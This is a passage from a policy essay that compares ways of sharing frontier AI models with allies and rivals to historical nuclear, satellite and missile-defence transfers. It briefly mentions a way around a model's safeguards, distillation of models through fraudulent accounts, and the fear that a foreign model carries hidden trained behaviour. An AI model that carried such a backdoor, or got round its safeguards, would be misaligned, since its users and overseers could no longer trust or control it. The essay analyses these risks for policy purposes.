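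The Americans had a respectable reason for the delay. A model that finds new flaws in software endangers anyone who has not yet repaired them, and a supplier may want its own defenders to start first. But the delay also kept experienced testers away when the developer could most easily have fixed what they found. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, calls the British position a system of "patronage" that depends on American companies and, officials suspect, on the American government. That description seems fair, because the institute's access depends on goodwill, whereas under the 1958 agreement the two governments at least decide jointly what information they need for defence planning.

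### Hosted access

With hosted access, an ally's ministries can use a model for any work the supplier permits, such as writing software or analysing intelligence. The supplier can read their requests unless it agrees not to. An intelligence agency may find this hard to accept, because its requests reveal what it knows and what worries it. France faced the same difficulty in 1973, when it had to show the Americans its warhead research to get their opinion on it.

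The supplier keeps the weights and does any fine-tuning, so the main way the model's abilities could leak is distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting its models' abilities this way, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. An allied government is easier to identify than thousands of fake customers, but it has legitimate reasons to send enormous numbers of requests, and these could hide distillation.

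A supplier can revoke an ally's hosted access to a model completely and at once. The United States has similar control over the American bombs that Britain's F-35A jets may carry, because Britain cannot use them without American permission.

The June cut-off shows how blunt such a power can be. The government's letter to Anthropic barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration it reviewed, the method found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

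Britain asked for an exemption over the following weekend. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*). American companies were among the first to get it back (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that the government was lifting the controls on both models.

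AUKUS also restricts reactor secrets by nationality, but named agencies vet each person, and there is a procedure for exceptions. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to tell which of its customers were foreign nationals. A supplier that wants to treat allies differently from everyone else has to set up vetting and an exceptions procedure before it needs them, or it can only serve everybody or nobody.

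### A locked copy on the ally's soil

A supplier could instead install an encrypted copy of the model in the ally's country, so that the ally could run it but not read the weights. A supplier might want this because, as *OML* (2024) explains, developers who release weights lose control over how people use them, while hosted services limit what customers can change. Since 2025, Google has sold a similar arrangement, in which its Gemini models run on customers' own premises, including on networks with no internet connection.

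The lock depends on remote attestation, a procedure by which a computer proves to someone elsewhere which software it is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key, so that outsiders can recognise a genuine chip.
2. The supplier ships the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key.
3. When the ally starts the machine, the processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint together with a random number that the supplier has just sent, which stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
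4. The supplier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
5. If both are right, the supplier sends the decryption key through a channel that only the approved software can read. The processor then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even the machine's administrators cannot open.

The arrangement most resembles the sealed reactors of AUKUS. A reactor keeps running if the two governments fall out, but the supplier of a model can stop it from working by declining to renew the decryption key, without having to collect the machine. The governments would have to negotiate how long each key lasted. A key that expired every day would give the supplier nearly as much control as hosted access, but the model would fail if an enemy cut the ally's undersea cables. With a key that lasted a year, the model would keep working through a war, including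 one that the supplier opposed.

Attestation can also protect the ally. If its experts may inspect the approved software, they can confirm that it does not send the ally's requests to the supplier. Each side would then keep its own secrets, much as Britain and France do at their shared test site in Valduc.

The hardware protection has known weaknesses. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a device, built from parts costing less than $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypted its memory, but the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted text, so the researchers could work out secrets by watching the traffic. They extracted attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel machine, which could be used to make an unprotected computer pass as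 a secure one, even for AI work on Nvidia's chips. Another team's attack, Battering RAM, published a few weeks earlier, needed only a $50 device but worked on an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these features to resist someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is sensible for a cloud company guarding its own building, but an ally with a locked copy has physical access from the day the machine arrives. The supplier would have to add tamper-evident cases, cameras or its own staff on site. These safeguards would have to work every time, because a thief who extracts the weights can copy them within hours, whereas one who opens a submarine reactor still has to process the fuel.

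Attestation also cannot prevent distillation, since it shows which software is running but not why the ally is querying the model. The approved software could limit the number of answers and refuse to retrain the model, which would slow an ally down but make the copy less useful. A locked copy therefore suits an ally with a lot to lose from being caught. It would be a poor defence against an intelligence service that had months alone with the machine and did not mind the consequences.

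### Handing over the weights

An ally that holds the weights can run the model in secret, retrain it for military work and remove its safeguards.

The supplier can demand that the ally delete the weights but cannot verify that every copy is gone. Even a very large model fits on a few portable drives. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. An allied ministry would guard a model much better than scattered academics, but it would also attract more capable spies.

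The nearest precedent for sharing AI models with allies is the exchange of weapon designs with Britain. In both cases, the supplier has to trust the recipient indefinitely because it cannot take back what it has shared.

The US government published terms for such transfers in January 2025 and abandoned them four months later. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies based in the United States and eighteen close partners, including Britain, France and Australia, could qualify for an exemption. The rule did not cover models with published weights or closed models weaker than the best published one, so the controls would have loosened automatically as published models improved. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it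 was rescinding the rule. It argued that the rule would stifle innovation and offend the dozens of countries outside the favoured group.

Under the rule, allies had at least known how they would be treated. Thirteen months later, the government controlled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending a letter to one company. Britain, which the old rule had favoured, had to ask for an exemption like anyone else.

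### Chips and data centres for the Gulf

The American government has attached more detailed conditions to chips than to models. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw up to five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as their own, and to align their security rules with American ones to prevent the technology from being diverted. The Emirati company G42 is building the first part, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

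These terms closely resemble those of the AUKUS treaty. The supplier delivers objects that it can count, limits who may have them and, in Abu Dhabi, has its own companies run them. Delivered chips keep working after a dispute, so American leverage comes mainly from the ability to withhold future shipments. The Emirates also gain some leverage, because American companies will rely on data centres that the Emirates paid for.

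President Trump's July 2025 order on exporting the American "AI technology stack" applies a similar idea more widely. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign customers complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications, with government help in financing them. Existing export controls still apply. One stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, but the packages would also make them more dependent on America. The June 2026 cut-off gave them a reason to hesitate, because a country that has bought everything from American suppliers has the most to lose from another such letter.

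### What a cut-off would cost

METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that time horizons on its tasks, which largely involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

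Suppose an ally holds a copy of the best model and the supplier stops all updates. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that the best models can manage would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). If the ally's copy could manage 27-hour tasks, about the best that METR has measured for public models, the newest models a year later would manage tasks of about 270 hours.

A short cut-off, by contrast, hurts hosted users more than holders of a frozen copy. The June order lasted about 19 days. Hosted users lost the two models entirely, while the same trend would have put a frozen copy only about 13 per cent behind.

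| What the ally has | The day after a cut-off | A year after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Its findings on existing models | Little knowledge of the newest models |
| Hosted access | Nothing from this supplier | Nothing from this supplier |
| A locked copy | A working model until the key expires | Nothing, or a model about ten times behind |
| The weights | A working model | A model about ten times behind, unless the ally has improved it |

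The tenfold figure overstates what the supplier can take away, because the ally can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the American leaders by some months. In early December 2026 the leading one was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the company Moonshot, as Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. If the best open-weight model is six months behind and improves at the same pace as the frontier, it will overtake the ally's frozen copy after six months. The ally can then switch, so it never has to fall behind by more than a factor of 2 to the power of 6/3.6, or about 3.2. If the lag is 3.6 months, the maximum is a factor of two.

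A defence ministry may refuse to rely on a Chinese model, even one running on its own machines, because it fears that the developer has trained hidden behaviour into it. The relevant lag for such a ministry is that of the best open model it trusts, which may be longer. The trend may also change. A tenfold lag on METR's measure does not make a model a tenth as useful, because the model can still do all the work it did before the cut-off. The gap matters most in contests such as cyber defence, where an attacker may have the newer model.

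Even so, an ally can prepare for an AI cut-off far more cheaply than Britain could prepare to lose Trident. It can keep a second model installed and tested, and make sure its software works with either. Most of a supplier's leverage is over allies that have neglected to do this.

### Proposals for conditional sharing

Several researchers have proposed making access to AI a reward for accepting rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) discusses three things that a leading state could share: the means of developing AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished systems; or part of the profits. A supplier could make access depend on compliance with safety protocols. In return, partners might help enforce export controls and protect the supplier's data and intellectual property.

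Much of that report concerns poorer countries rather than military allies, but its warnings apply to both. Sharing can spread dangerous abilities, and a powerful state can use it to force weaker ones into policies they would not otherwise choose. The report also points out that a country that wants technological independence sees such pressure as a fault, while the supplier may see it as a benefit. Nixon's and Ford's officials were open about this when they discussed France.

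*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a plan for allies in which the United States would lead a partnership of governments and companies. Users in member countries could access the partnership's models through a central service. Or the partnership could transfer a model to a licensed organisation in each country, which could fine-tune it and offer its own service there. The central service would leave members as exposed as Britain was in June 2026. Licensed organisations would give members a fallback, but the partnership would have to trust every organisation's security, and one careless member could compromise the model for all of them.

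Other proposals focus on what the recipient must do in return. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests offering countries membership of an international AI body, and access to its safe technology, if they regulate AI more strictly or limit its military development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a certification scheme in which states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would work as a much broader ban on onward transfer than the nuclear bans, which cover only what the supplier provided.

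### Objections to the nuclear comparison

The most obvious difference between AI models and reactors is that models are much easier to copy. But the United States has also shared nuclear designs, which are easy to copy, and it protected them by choosing recipients carefully and controlling who saw them. The ease of copying is a good reason to be as careful with model weights as with warhead designs. It is less of a concern with hosted access, because the ally never receives the weights.

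Ownership also differs, since the US government controlled nuclear secrets from the beginning, whereas private companies develop AI models and need to sell them. This difference became less important in 2026. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in July the administration began deciding which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made themselves. However, a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Private firms have also carried out nuclear transfers under government control, as Westinghouse did when it supplied the reactor for Britain's first nuclear submarine. AI sharing still lacks a settled law like the Atomic Energy Act, which specified what kinds of help every ally could ask for and who would decide. American policy on sharing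 AI with Britain changed direction several times between June and October.

Unlike a warhead, an AI model has many uses. A clause like the one in the 1958 agreement, which limits Britain to using American information for defence in the mutual interest, would mean little for a model that the government also uses to answer taxpayers' letters. Suppliers can address this by controlling particular abilities instead of whole models. They already do so when they give the public a model with cyber safeguards and let selected testers use it without them. The controlled item is then the version without safeguards, which only a few people in the allied country need.

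The objection that inspectors would have nothing to count is harder to answer. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and the AUKUS negotiators can at least agree on how many reactors there are. For AI, the usual proposal is to count specialised chips, because advanced AI needs large numbers of them and they are expensive and traceable. The Gulf agreements treat chips this way. However, a chip count shows how much computing an ally can do and not which model it is running, so an ally could run a forbidden copy on chips it had openly bought for its hospitals. A supplier of weights therefore has no equivalent of nuclear safeguards and would be relying on the ally's honesty, as the United States has relied on Britain's since 1958.

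### What an AI "substantial progress" test would measure

The closest AI equivalent of Congress's 1958 test would be whether an ally could train a model near the frontier without foreign help, and train another when that one became obsolete.

A single model's results would be weak evidence that an ally could build the next one, because it could score well by fine-tuning an open-weight model or distilling a foreign one. The amount of computing used in training is easier to define, and the 2025 rule used it to decide which models to control. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold soon admits much weaker programmes than its drafters intended. A test based on distance from the frontier would stay current, though a country that paused development for four months could fail it.

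Very few allies would pass this test. In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, with companies in France, Canada and the Emirates trying to join them. Britain would be an awkward case because it has the government testers and some of the world's best researchers, but many of those researchers work for Google DeepMind, which an American company owns. China would pass easily, so the test would be useful only alongside the separate requirement that the recipient be an ally.

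The main argument for the nuclear-sharing test, that helping an existing nuclear power does not create a new one, also holds for an ally that can already train dangerous models. With other allies, the supplier's main worry is usually theft or misuse, and it can judge little about either risk from an ally's skill in training models. A supplier would learn more by asking whether the ally can keep the weights from a foreign intelligence service, control who uses them and report a loss promptly. Britain, for example, had made plenty of progress towards a bomb by 1950 but had still employed Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, in its programme.

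## Past transfers to adversaries and to allies that became adversaries

Britain, France and Australia were American allies when the United States helped them. Suppliers have rarely offered technology to an adversary, or to an ally that soon became one.

### Whom nuclear states have helped

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists twelve states without nuclear weapons that received "sensitive" nuclear assistance from another state up to the year 2000. Assistance counted as sensitive if the supplier helped design or build a weapon, gave a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped build a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. France helped five of the twelve: Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt. The Soviet Union helped China, which later helped Pakistan, Iran and Algeria. Pakistan then helped Iran, Libya and North Korea. The United States is not listed as a supplier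 because Britain and France already had weapons when it shared designs with Britain and advised France. None of the twelve recipients was an enemy of its supplier when the help began.

*Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2010) explains this pattern by asking who loses when another country gets nuclear weapons. A state strong enough to invade that country loses the most, because it can no longer invade or credibly threaten to. A weaker state loses little, and it gains if the new weapons constrain a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expected suppliers to help countries they could not have invaded and countries that shared an enemy with them. He also expected less help from states that relied on a superpower for protection, because the superpower would object.

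An earlier article with the same title, Kroenig (2009), tested these ideas on data for 1951 to 2000 and found support for all three, but little effect from economic motives. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to supply, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008). France and Israel fit the theory well because both opposed Nasser's Egypt, which was backing the rebels against French rule in Algeria.

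*Importing the Bomb* estimates how sensitive nuclear assistance and other factors changed the chance that a country without the bomb would get it in a given year. It covers 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, it finds that sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the chance was a little over four times as high with assistance as without it.

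These figures rest on very few cases. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The 95 per cent range is therefore wide, from about twice the risk to about 28 times. Dropping any one of the three countries did not change the main result, but how Kroenig classified other countries also matters. The article describes Egypt as a country that suppliers repeatedly turned away, yet lists it as a recipient of French help in 1980.

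CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that there are so few cases of proliferation that reclassifying a handful of them can undermine a finding. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, Solingen agrees with another critic that most quantitative studies explain proliferation poorly and fail to predict cases outside their own data.

Other critics think Kroenig underrates commerce. George Michael's review of *Exporting the Bomb* cites North Korea's help to Syria and A. Q. Khan's smuggling network. Money held that network together, regardless of what Pakistan's government hoped to gain. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that suppliers mainly compete for market share, so buyers can play them off against each other. The great powers try to restrain this trade and succeed most often when one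 of them dominates or when their rivalry is mild.

The two theories disagree about why suppliers sell, but both suggest problems for anyone who wants to control a recipient. If a supplier helps because of a common enemy, the help may stop when the two governments no longer agree about that enemy, as happened between the Soviet Union and China. If suppliers compete, a recipient that one of them refuses can go to another, as happened with North Korea.

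### The bomb that Moscow promised China

Khrushchev was at first reluctant to share nuclear technology with China because it could erode Soviet military superiority within the communist bloc, according to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*. In 1954 he agreed to help China with atomic energy. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives, argues that he needed Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. In return for the help, China publicly backed Soviet positions on disarmament.

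Soviet help to China became military with a secret accord of 15 October 1957, in which Moscow promised a sample atomic bomb and the accompanying technical data. From 1958 the Soviet Union also supplied key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a plutonium plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. Moscow could see much of what was happening because Soviet specialists worked inside the Chinese programme, but further deliveries did not depend on China passing an inspection.

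In August 1958 China began shelling islands held by the rival government on Taiwan, which risked a war with the United States. Kroenig thinks the crisis gave Moscow a reason to strengthen China against an American attack. Shen and Xia think it unnerved the Soviet leaders and led Khrushchev to break his promise. Both may be right, since the crisis could have increased China's need for help while also showing that China was a riskier ally to arm.

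China's leaders had also talked rather casually about nuclear war. Early in 1955 their ambassador told a Soviet official that China could lose 100 million people or more in an American attack and keep fighting, according to the Wilson Center. Soviet diplomats collected such remarks after the alliance had broken down, so their files seem partly intended to justify the break. But this remark was made more than two years before Moscow promised China the bomb, so it had not seemed a reason to refuse at the time.

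In June 1959 Moscow wrote to China that it would not send the sample bomb after all, citing the nuclear test-ban talks then under way in Geneva. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that the bomb had been packed and ready to go. By August 1960 he had withdrawn every Soviet specialist working on the Chinese programme. Michael's review states that China did receive a prototype, but Shen and Xia's archival account is better evidence.

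China kept the half-built plants, the equipment that had arrived and the people the Soviets had trained. It finished the Lanzhou plant itself and used uranium from there in its first bomb, which it tested on 16 October 1964. The test came a little over five years after Moscow withdrew its promise and four years after the last specialists left. Britain took about six years to test its first bomb after the American cut-off of 1946.

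Soviet leaders and scientists later claimed that their help had saved China at least fifteen years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects this, arguing that much of the aid was vague or never arrived and that Soviet help held China back in the longer term. The Soviet figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that China could not have tested a bomb alone before about 1979, although it did much of the work alone between 1960 and 1964. Still, the Soviet Union had given China a start on enrichment, which is usually the slowest part of building a uranium bomb.

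Khrushchev withheld a sample atomic bomb from China, but he had already supplied something less alarming and more useful, the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou. The bomb would have shown Chinese engineers a working design, but they could not have copied it without enriched uranium from a plant like Lanzhou. AUKUS does the reverse by giving Australia finished reactors but none of the technology for making their fuel.

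According to Michael, by the late 1960s Soviet leaders were considering an attack on the Chinese arsenal they had helped to create. The Soviet Union also had no say over what China did next. In the 1980s China gave Pakistan a weapon design, about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and enrichment technology.

### Two reactors for North Korea

The United States was much more careful with North Korea, which had never been its ally. In the early 1990s IAEA inspectors suspected that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The two governments defused the resulting crisis with the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its nuclear programme, and the United States agreed to arrange for it to receive two large power reactors of a type less useful for making weapons-grade plutonium (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S.-North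 Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*).

The freeze covered one working reactor, two larger ones under construction and a partly finished plant for extracting plutonium, according to KEDO, the international consortium set up to build the new reactors. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the cost of the new reactors. The United States would arrange fuel oil for North Korea until the first one was running.

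Neither side trusted the other to go first, so the agreement divided the exchange into stages. The main ones, drawn largely from the text in "The World and Japan" Database (1994), were these:

| Stage | What North Korea would receive | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Fuel oil every year | Freeze its reactors and plutonium plant, let the IAEA watch them, and stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
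| Once it signed the supply contract | Construction of the new power station | Accept routine inspections at sites outside the freeze |
| When a significant portion was complete | Key nuclear parts, after it had met the conditions | Comply fully with its IAEA safeguards agreement, including accounting for past material |
| When the project was complete | Two working reactors | Finish dismantling its old reactors |

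The third stage protected the suppliers best. They could put up buildings without giving North Korea anything useful for a bomb. North Korea would then have to accept whatever inspections the IAEA thought necessary before it received any nuclear components, according to an American fact sheet reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1996). If it refused, the suppliers would withhold the components and the building would stay unfinished.

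North Korea also had reason to worry, because it was giving up existing reactors for ones that had not been built. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) promised to use "the full powers of my office" to get the new reactors financed and built. But the letter could not bind the next president or oblige Congress to pay.

The first reactor was due in 2003, but by 2002 it was unlikely to run before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. The delay also postponed North Korea's hardest obligation, which was to allow a full IAEA investigation of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA expected to need three or four years for this work, but North Korea did not have to allow the full investigation until construction was well advanced. Because the suppliers were late, North Korea could keep the amount secret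 for longer without breaking that part of the agreement.

In October 2002 American officials announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea denied having said so but later acknowledged the programme, according to the Arms Control Association. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea announced that it would restart its frozen facilities, and it expelled the inspectors at the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. KEDO halted construction that year and abandoned the project in 2006, a few months before North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb.

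Holding back the key parts worked, in that North Korea never received a reactor or any of the nuclear components. The freeze also kept its known plutonium facilities idle for eight years. But North Korea already had its old reactor and enough used fuel for several bombs, and the suppliers could not control what other suppliers gave it. According to Kroenig's list, Pakistan began helping North Korea with enrichment in 1997, while KEDO was preparing the site for the new reactors.

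Stopping the oil shipments was KEDO's quickest way to apply pressure, and North Korea ended the freeze within weeks of the cutoff. No one can know whether it would have kept the freeze if the oil had continued. Its enrichment work suggests that it wanted a second route to a bomb in any case. But a supplier has little leverage in a crisis if it can withhold only things the recipient can live without.

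### American satellites on Chinese rockets

American companies wanted cheap satellite launches, which China could provide. In 1988, President Reagan agreed to let China launch American-made satellites on conditions meant to stop it from learning how they worked. The satellites travelled in sealed containers, and their American owners or makers kept control of them until launch. Pentagon monitors were supposed to watch, but some launches in the mid-1990s had none.

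A Long March rocket carrying the Apstar-2 satellite, made by the American company Hughes, exploded on 26 January 1995. On 15 February 1996 another Long March, carrying Intelsat 708, crashed seconds after lift-off. The Chinese launch company blamed a broken wire in the rocket's guidance system. The explanation did not satisfy insurers, who in March insisted on an independent review before they would cover further launches, according to the Cox Report, a congressional investigation published by GovInfo. Loral, which had built Intelsat 708, organised the review.

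According to the same report, the reviewers questioned the Chinese explanation and pointed to a different part of the guidance system. Chinese engineers later concluded that the fault was there. Loral had sent the review's findings to China without the export licence that the US government said was required. GovInfo's *The Role of Commercial Space Insurance in Technology Transfer to the PRC* describes how controlled information also passed among the insurers and reinsurers.

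The reviewers' advice closely resembled the "negative guidance" that Kissinger had discussed with the French. They could tell Chinese engineers that their diagnosis was wrong without handing over an American design. But the White House had chosen to help the French. In the Chinese case, the companies and insurers had commercial reasons to find the fault quickly, and the U.S. government learned only afterwards what the reviewers had said.

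How much harm this did is disputed. Rockets and long-range missiles need similar guidance systems, and the Cox Report concluded that the advice had made Chinese rockets more reliable for both military and civilian purposes. The Chinese government's rebuttal, FAS's *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), accused the committee of "making a fuss" about the two failures. China reported 28 successful launches in a row after 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. That record is consistent with the American charge but doesn't prove it, because Chinese engineers had strong reasons of their own to improve their rockets after such public failures.

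The US government could not take back the advice American companies had given China, so it punished the companies. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002, and Hughes and its new owner, Boeing, settled for $32 million in 2003. Lockheed Martin had agreed to pay $13 million in 2000 over another satellite case. Congress moved satellite licensing from the Commerce Department back to the State Department in March 1999, and launches of American satellites from China soon stopped.

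The safeguards protected the satellites well, but nobody had planned as carefully for what American engineers might say about the rockets. Even the crash of Intelsat 708 probably exposed little of the satellite's most sensitive equipment. Loral never recovered two encryption boards from the wreckage, but investigators thought the explosion had most likely destroyed them.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

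In the last case, the Soviet Union refused to believe an American offer to share missile defences. In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles. He thought it a safer basis for peace than the threat of mutual destruction. Gorbachev feared that it would let the United States strike first and then block any Soviet retaliation. When they met at Geneva in 1985, Reagan responded by offering to share the system, according to the Nuclear Museum.

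Reagan repeated his offer to share the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev replied that he could not take it seriously, according to the American record of the morning session on 12 October, published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. He said the Americans would not share oil-drilling equipment, computer-guided machine tools or even milking machines, so sharing SDI would be a second American revolution.

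Gorbachev had a point about the oil equipment, because Reagan had restricted sales of it to the Soviet Union in 1981. The written American proposals also gave him little reassurance. In a letter in July 1986, Reagan had proposed that a side wishing to deploy missile defences should first offer a plan for sharing them, but could deploy them anyway if two years of talks produced no agreement. The last American proposal at Reykjavik, read out in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), does not mention sharing. For ten years, both countries would have stayed in the treaty limiting missile defences while they eliminated their ballistic missiles. After that, either could have deployed defences.

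The talks broke down over testing. Gorbachev wanted to confine work on SDI to laboratories during the ten years, and Reagan refused, according to the U.S. State Department's *Cold War* (1986). Jack Matlock, one of Reagan's advisers, later argued that the limits would hardly have affected research so early on, according to Wikiwand's *Reykjavík Summit*. The National Security Archive judges that the wider deal to abolish nuclear weapons would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had.

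Reagan seems to have meant the offer sincerely, but that gave Gorbachev little assurance. The system did not exist yet and would take many years to build. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, and nothing obliged a later president or Congress to share the system. Sharing it would also have created a military risk for the United States, because engineers who understand how a shield works can more easily defeat it. A Soviet planner could reasonably expect some future American government to withdraw the offer for that reason.

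Smaller transfers might have made the promise more believable. If the United States had been selling the Soviet Union machine tools for years, under conditions that both sides kept, Gorbachev would have had some evidence of how Washington treated such commitments. The Agreed Framework at least began with oil, which North Korea could receive and count within months.

### How the four cases compare

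| | Soviet help to China | Reactors for North Korea | Satellites launched in China | Missile defence for Moscow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the object sealed? | No | Not needed, as no nuclear parts arrived | Yes | Nothing to seal |
| Was delivery staged? | The bomb was due after other help, but China had no inspection to pass | Yes, with key parts held until inspectors were satisfied | No, but each satellite needed American approval | No agreed schedule |
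| Who watched? | Soviet specialists, until 1960 | The IAEA at the frozen sites, and KEDO at the new one | Pentagon monitors at most launches | Nobody |
| What leaked? | Moscow gave the knowledge openly, and China later helped Pakistan | No reactor secrets of military value are known to have leaked | Advice on why the rockets failed | Nothing |
| What could the supplier take back? | The specialists and the promised bomb | Future oil and undelivered parts | Satellites before launch, but not the advice | Only the offer |

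Most entries in the last row are things the recipient did not yet have. Physical possession mattered more than ownership, even for ordinary equipment. When KEDO's last workers left North Korea in January 2006, the government would not let them take their construction vehicles and machinery.

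## Which terms could bind an adversary that receives AI

American law lets the president share military nuclear technology only with a country that takes part in an alliance with the United States and contributes to mutual defence. An adversary meets neither condition, even if it keeps secrets well. No such statute covers AI models, so a government could offer a rival limited use of a model, perhaps to fight a disease that threatens both countries or as part of a wider bargain. But several of the terms it uses with allies would not work with a rival.

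### The allied terms, one at a time

Three of those terms rest mainly on trust and law: contribution to mutual defence, use only for shared purposes, and originator consent.

The defence condition means that help which strengthens an ally also strengthens the supplier. When help strengthens an adversary instead, it weakens the supplier, which can still ask for restraint in return. But restraint is easy to reverse, as North Korea showed when it ended its nuclear freeze.

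The United States trusts Britain to use American information only in the mutual interest. Rivals also have some mutual interests, such as keeping dangerous models away from terrorists, but neither would accept the other's word about how it used a model. The supplier could instead program the model to refuse requests outside an agreed subject, but that works only if the purpose is clear from the request. For example, an explanation of how a power grid recovers from a fault is as useful to a saboteur as to an engineer.

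A more basic problem with originator consent is that the United States and China disagree about what counts as taking a model's abilities. In July 2026, American officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu about distillation. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

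The other terms (security inspections, recall and dependence on future supply) can still bind an adversary in a reduced form if they rely on physical design or staged delivery rather than trust.

AUKUS partners let each other's security specialists visit, but China and the United States would each assume that the other's inspectors in its computing centres were spies. A recipient might still let a supplier's inspectors into a building that held only the supplier's machines. The inspectors could confirm that nobody had opened the machines, but not what the recipient had done with the AI's answers.

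A legal right to recall equipment is of little use against an adversary that already has it. A locked model with an expiring key would work better, though the adversary would keep whatever it had already learned.

Dependence on future supply requires the least goodwill, since the supplier can enforce the terms by stopping deliveries. It fails if the recipient doesn't want the next delivery, and an adversary has good reason to reach that point quickly. China's response to American AI chips is a recent example.

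### US–China dealings in late 2026

In January 2026 the United States began to consider individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H200 second-tier and said it remained the most advanced chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

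Beijing was wary of the offer. It let in a limited number of chips from August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. It wanted to reduce its dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China but did not explain why.

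Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries until a new Commerce Department rule restricted this. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre anywhere in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold for "significant" is roughly 760 H200s. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

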